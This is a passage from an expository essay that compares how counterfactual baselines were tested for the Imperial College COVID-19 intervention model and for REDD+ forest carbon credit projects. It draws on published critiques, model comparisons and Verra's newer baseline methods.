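Antibody surveys provided a more useful check. The model estimated that 5.5% of people in Spain had been infected, and a large Spanish survey found a very similar share. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* that without a suitable fatality rate, the same deaths could mean either that interventions ended the first wave or that immunity did. A survey can distinguish between these explanations because the second requires far more infections, but it cannot separate the effect of government orders from that of voluntary caution, since both prevent infections.

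### Whether the data could separate the interventions

A group of Swedish engineers, including Kristian Soltesz, ran the Imperial team's published code and questioned the finding about lockdown. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) summarise the work in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*. The 11 governments introduced all their interventions within 22 days, most of them in a single week. If two measures always begin together, only their joint effect can be identified. Even if they begin a few days apart, the data contain very little information about each one's effect, because deaths follow weeks later after varying delays.

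Gustafsson and colleagues rewrote the model as a linear regression and calculated the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of the interventions' effects could have. In units of the noise variance, it was between 0.010 and 0.039 for each of the five interventions, but only 0.0015 for the sum of their effects.

When the data cannot show how much each intervention contributed to a total effect, the prior distribution may determine the split. The prior in the Imperial model favoured explanations in which one intervention produced nearly all of the effect. Drawing on a calculation by Nicholas Lewis, Gustafsson and colleagues reported that, for the same total effect, the prior density was 0.0023 if the model's six effects were equal and 64.3 if one dominated.

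Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its R also fell below 1. The model attributed the fall to another measure, whose effect was almost as large in Sweden as that of lockdown elsewhere, but small in the other ten countries. This measure could be the school closures, the ban on public events or the advice to keep a distance, depending on definitions such as the size of gathering that counted as a public event, or whether closing only high schools and universities counted as a school closure.

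The model could match Swedish deaths because it included a separate effect for each country's last intervention. Sweden's effect was fitted to Swedish data, which could otherwise have exposed the error, just as the constant for Texas in Keane and Wolpin's welfare models was fitted to Texas data. The good match was therefore weak evidence that the model correctly explained how Sweden had managed without a lockdown.

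By Marschak's maxim, this criticism matters less for the total number of deaths averted. Estimating deaths without any of the interventions requires only their combined effect, which the data determine much better than their separate effects. But the model estimates that combined effect from the whole fall in R during March, including any part due to voluntary caution. It has no term for caution, so it attributes that part to government policy.

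### Similar fit and different attributions

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared two models that the Imperial team had developed. In one, R changes only when an intervention begins, as in the study of 11 countries. In the other, which the team had applied to the United States, R depends on how much people move around, measured with Google data, and can also drift from week to week. Judged by eye, the two models fitted daily deaths about equally well, but their estimates of what had happened by the day of lockdown differed.

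| Country | Intervention model, R the day before lockdown | Intervention model, R at lockdown | Mobility model, R at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the intervention model, R stays high until lockdown and then falls sharply. In the mobility model, R falls before lockdown, to below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down and to between 1 and 1.3 in another three, though Belgium is a clear exception. The mobility model did better on three standard criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity. On one of them, where lower is better, it scored 5,627 against the intervention model's 5,658.

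Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were grossly exaggerated and criticised the Imperial team for publishing only one of its models. Chin's team published the study in 2021 under a more cautious title, which describes estimates of lockdown's benefits as not robust and heavily dependent on the choice of model.

That later title describes their evidence better than the claim of gross exaggeration does. A better score does not show that the mobility model is right about causes, for the reason Ebbes and colleagues gave about prices and sales. Mobility is also partly a result of policy. If a government bans events on Monday and orders a lockdown on Friday, a fall in movement on Wednesday may be due to the ban, to fear or to both. The comparison is good evidence against attributing the whole fall in R to lockdown, but it provides little evidence of how far R would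 have fallen without any government action.

The Imperial team suggested combining mobility with lockdown in one model, so Chin and colleagues tried a version with mobility and all the interventions. The estimated effect of lockdown was statistically distinguishable from zero with data up to 12 July, but not with data up to 5 May. They advised against drawing conclusions from this version because interventions affect mobility in ways the model does not capture.

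Several members of the Imperial team defended their approach in the paper by Bhatt and colleagues, writing that the validity of their estimates "was borne out by the subsequent course of the epidemic". They accepted that interventions and mobility are confounded, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Later waves of infection support the original analysis's finding that most Europeans were still susceptible in May 2020, but they do not show that R would have stayed near 3.8 in March and April, because by the time of those waves people knew about the virus and many restrictions had changed. Bhatt and colleagues also advise readers to treat forecasts from such models as scenarios rather than predictions, since policy changes quickly.

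### Withholding whole countries

Sharma and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing eight models, including a version of the Imperial one, using data on nine interventions in 41 countries from January to May 2020. They withheld Germany, Romania, Mexico, Italy, Austria and Portugal. For each withheld country, they used only the first 14 days of cases and deaths to estimate R₀ and the size of the initial outbreak. They then predicted later cases and deaths from those estimates, the dates of the country's interventions and the effects estimated elsewhere.

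All eight models predicted the withheld countries about equally well. They differed much more in a second test, in which the researchers left out one intervention at a time and checked whether the estimated effects of the others changed. If leaving out school closures greatly increases the estimated effect of banning events, the model's estimates probably also include the effects of things nobody recorded, such as voluntary caution. Models that allowed for random variation in transmission did better on both tests, so Sharma and colleagues set aside the others, including the Imperial version.

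They then varied the data and the assumptions about the disease, running more than 600 analyses in total. Closing schools and universities together was consistently among the most effective measures, while stay-at-home orders had a modest effect.

These results support the estimates in *Inferring the Effectiveness of Government Interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner and colleagues, 2021), which came from an overlapping team. Brauner and colleagues estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people reduced R by 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses by 27%. They estimated that adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures reduced R by a further 13%, with an interval from −5% to 31%.

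Part of the contrast with the Imperial estimate of 81% for lockdown is a matter of definition, because a lockdown usually closes businesses and bans gatherings as well. The totals are much closer. If the four measures act independently, the share of transmission that remains is

0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.87 = 0.23,

which is a reduction of 77%, against 82% in the Imperial study. This is the pattern Gustafsson and colleagues' calculation would lead one to expect, in which studies agree about the sum and disagree about its parts.

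Agreement about the sum does not establish the baseline, because people in the six withheld countries also became cautious at about the time their governments acted. A model can therefore predict those countries well even if its estimates of government effects include the effects of caution. Sharma and colleagues regard holdout tests mainly as a way to rule out bad models, and they advise against treating their own estimates as causal effects.

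Comparing places that acted at different times can separate the effect of a policy from some of the voluntary caution those places shared. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applies three common methods to American data. The methods without a comparison group tended to give larger estimates, because people had changed their behaviour voluntarily at the same time as the interventions. *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, by Müller, Padberg and colleagues, reanalyses the official evaluation of Germany's measures with nine statistical methods, which gave inconsistent results.

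### How a forest project earns credits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Projects that protect threatened forests earn them under a scheme known as REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Before deductions for various risks,

credits = (forecast loss − actual loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare.

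Suppose a project forecasts that 1,000 hectares of forest a year would disappear without protection, and 400 do. If each hectare holds the equivalent of 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 300,000 credits a year, one for each tonne. But if similar unprotected forest lost only 450 hectares, the project saved 50 hectares, worth 25,000 credits. The remaining 275,000 credits, or 92% of the total, come from an error in the forecast.

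Most projects followed rules set by Verra, a non-profit that runs the largest register of voluntary credits. Under its older rules, a developer typically chose a reference region with similar pressures on the forest, measured past losses there from satellite images, and projected them forward using an average, a trend or a model with variables such as population. The developer then mapped where the losses were likely to occur to estimate how much would fall inside the project.

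One of these sets of rules, VM0015, included a form of held-out test, in which developers fitted the map to one part of the historical data and compared it with another. This tested whether the map put deforestation in the right places, but the number of credits depends mainly on the total amount of deforestation. A map can correctly show that clearing follows roads even if the forecast total is twice what will occur.

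Developers also earned more by forecasting too much deforestation than by forecasting correctly, and they could raise their forecasts through their choice of region and method. Schorfheide and Wolpin's modellers had a similar incentive to adjust their models, but their policymaker could withhold the outcomes from them and pay them for accuracy.

### Comparing the forecasts with unprotected forest

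*Overstated Carbon Emission Reductions from Voluntary REDD+ Projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) tested the baseline forecasts of 12 projects. For each project, the study used synthetic control to construct a comparison from unprotected areas, then checked the forecast against later forest loss there. The forecasts were consistently too high, and the study found no systematic evidence that the projects had reduced deforestation by the amounts claimed.

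They attribute part of the gap to a fall in deforestation across the whole Brazilian Amazon. According to Brazil's space research agency, annual losses fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012. This drop is similar to Hendry and Mizon's level shift. Even an honest and careful developer who extended the losses of the early 2000s would have forecast far too much clearing.

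West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 26 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Action Needed to Make Carbon Offsets from Forest Conservation Work for Climate Change Mitigation* reports that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation and that the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The 18 projects with enough information to compare credits had expected to generate up to 89 million by 2020, but the comparison with unprotected forest supported 5.4 million, or 6% of that.

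Mitchard and colleagues (2023) disputed these results in *Serious Errors Impair an Assessment of Forest Carbon Projects*. They argued that the study used unsuitable data on forest loss, that its comparison areas were poorly matched and unstable, and that calculation errors biased it against finding an effect. Verra also objected to the study's comparison areas and data.

The objection about data could matter a great deal. Suppose a project reduces losses from 450 hectares to 240, but the satellite data detect only half of all clearing. The measured losses are then 225 and 120 hectares, so the project appears to save 105 hectares instead of 210. The developer's forecast is based on more detailed maps and is not halved, so the share of credits that appears justified is too low. Such an error would change the 6% figure, but it would have to be very large for most of the credits to be justified.

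West has continued to defend the broader conclusion. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) argue in *Methodological Issues with Deforestation Baselines Compromise the Integrity of Carbon Offsets from REDD+* that the approved methods for setting baselines are flawed, not only the way particular developers used them.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voluntary REDD+ Projects at Reducing Deforestation and Degradation in the Moist Tropics*, matched small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots outside and found 47% less deforestation inside during the projects' first five years. This conflicts with the finding that most projects achieved little, but not necessarily with the finding that they received too many credits. For example, if similar forest outside a project loses 450 hectares, a project that cuts this loss by 47% loses about 240 hectares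 and saves 210. If the forecast loss without the project was 1,000 hectares, the project earns credits for 760 hectares, and only 28% of them are justified.

### New rules for baselines

In November 2023, Verra published a new method, VM0048, which gives developers much less control over the forecast. For unplanned deforestation, Verra measures past losses over a whole country or province, uses them to set a total for the coming years, and divides that total among places according to a risk map. The baseline lasts six years before an update. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the method in November 2024.

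The change addresses the incentive problem by preventing developers from choosing a convenient reference region. It also prevents the projects in a province from collectively claiming to have stopped more deforestation than was expected there. But the baseline is still a forecast based on past losses, so a lasting change in the rate of loss can make it badly wrong. In the Brazilian Amazon, losses averaged about 19,600 square kilometres a year from 1996 to 2005 and about 10,000 a year over the next six years. Even without manipulation, a baseline equal to the ten-year average would have been almost twice the actual losses.

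Verra could avoid this error by calculating the baseline afterwards from similar unprotected forest. It already allows something similar under VM0045, a method that compares improved forest management projects with matched plots elsewhere. But investors would not know in advance how many credits a project would earn. West and colleagues wrote in 2020 that forest finance has to balance investors' risk against the accuracy of the credits.

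### Why only one baseline met its test

The two baselines have a similar weakness. The Imperial team extended the value of R from the weeks before governments acted, and the developers extended past rates of deforestation. Both R and deforestation could have fallen for reasons other than the interventions being evaluated, such as fear of infection or, in Brazil, national policies against clearing.

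For forests, researchers could see such a fall because satellites kept recording losses in large areas that no project protected. The comparison is imperfect because a project may drive loggers into the neighbouring forest it is compared with, which raises losses there and makes the project look more effective than it was. But researchers can choose areas further away, check the match at placebo dates and argue about which data are better, as West's critics have done.

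There was no such group in the epidemic, because all 11 governments intervened in March 2020. Sweden had no lockdown but adopted the other four types of measure, so its data can help estimate what lockdown added, but not what would have happened if a government had done nothing. Places that acted a week or two later provide evidence only about that delay, which is too short to show how cautious people would have become as deaths mounted. An analyst who wants the longer baseline has to model that caution, using evidence on how people respond to risk.

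Even where a comparison group exists, the check may come too late to affect decisions. By November 2021, buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from the projects in the 2023 study to offset their emissions, almost three times the number that West and colleagues could support.
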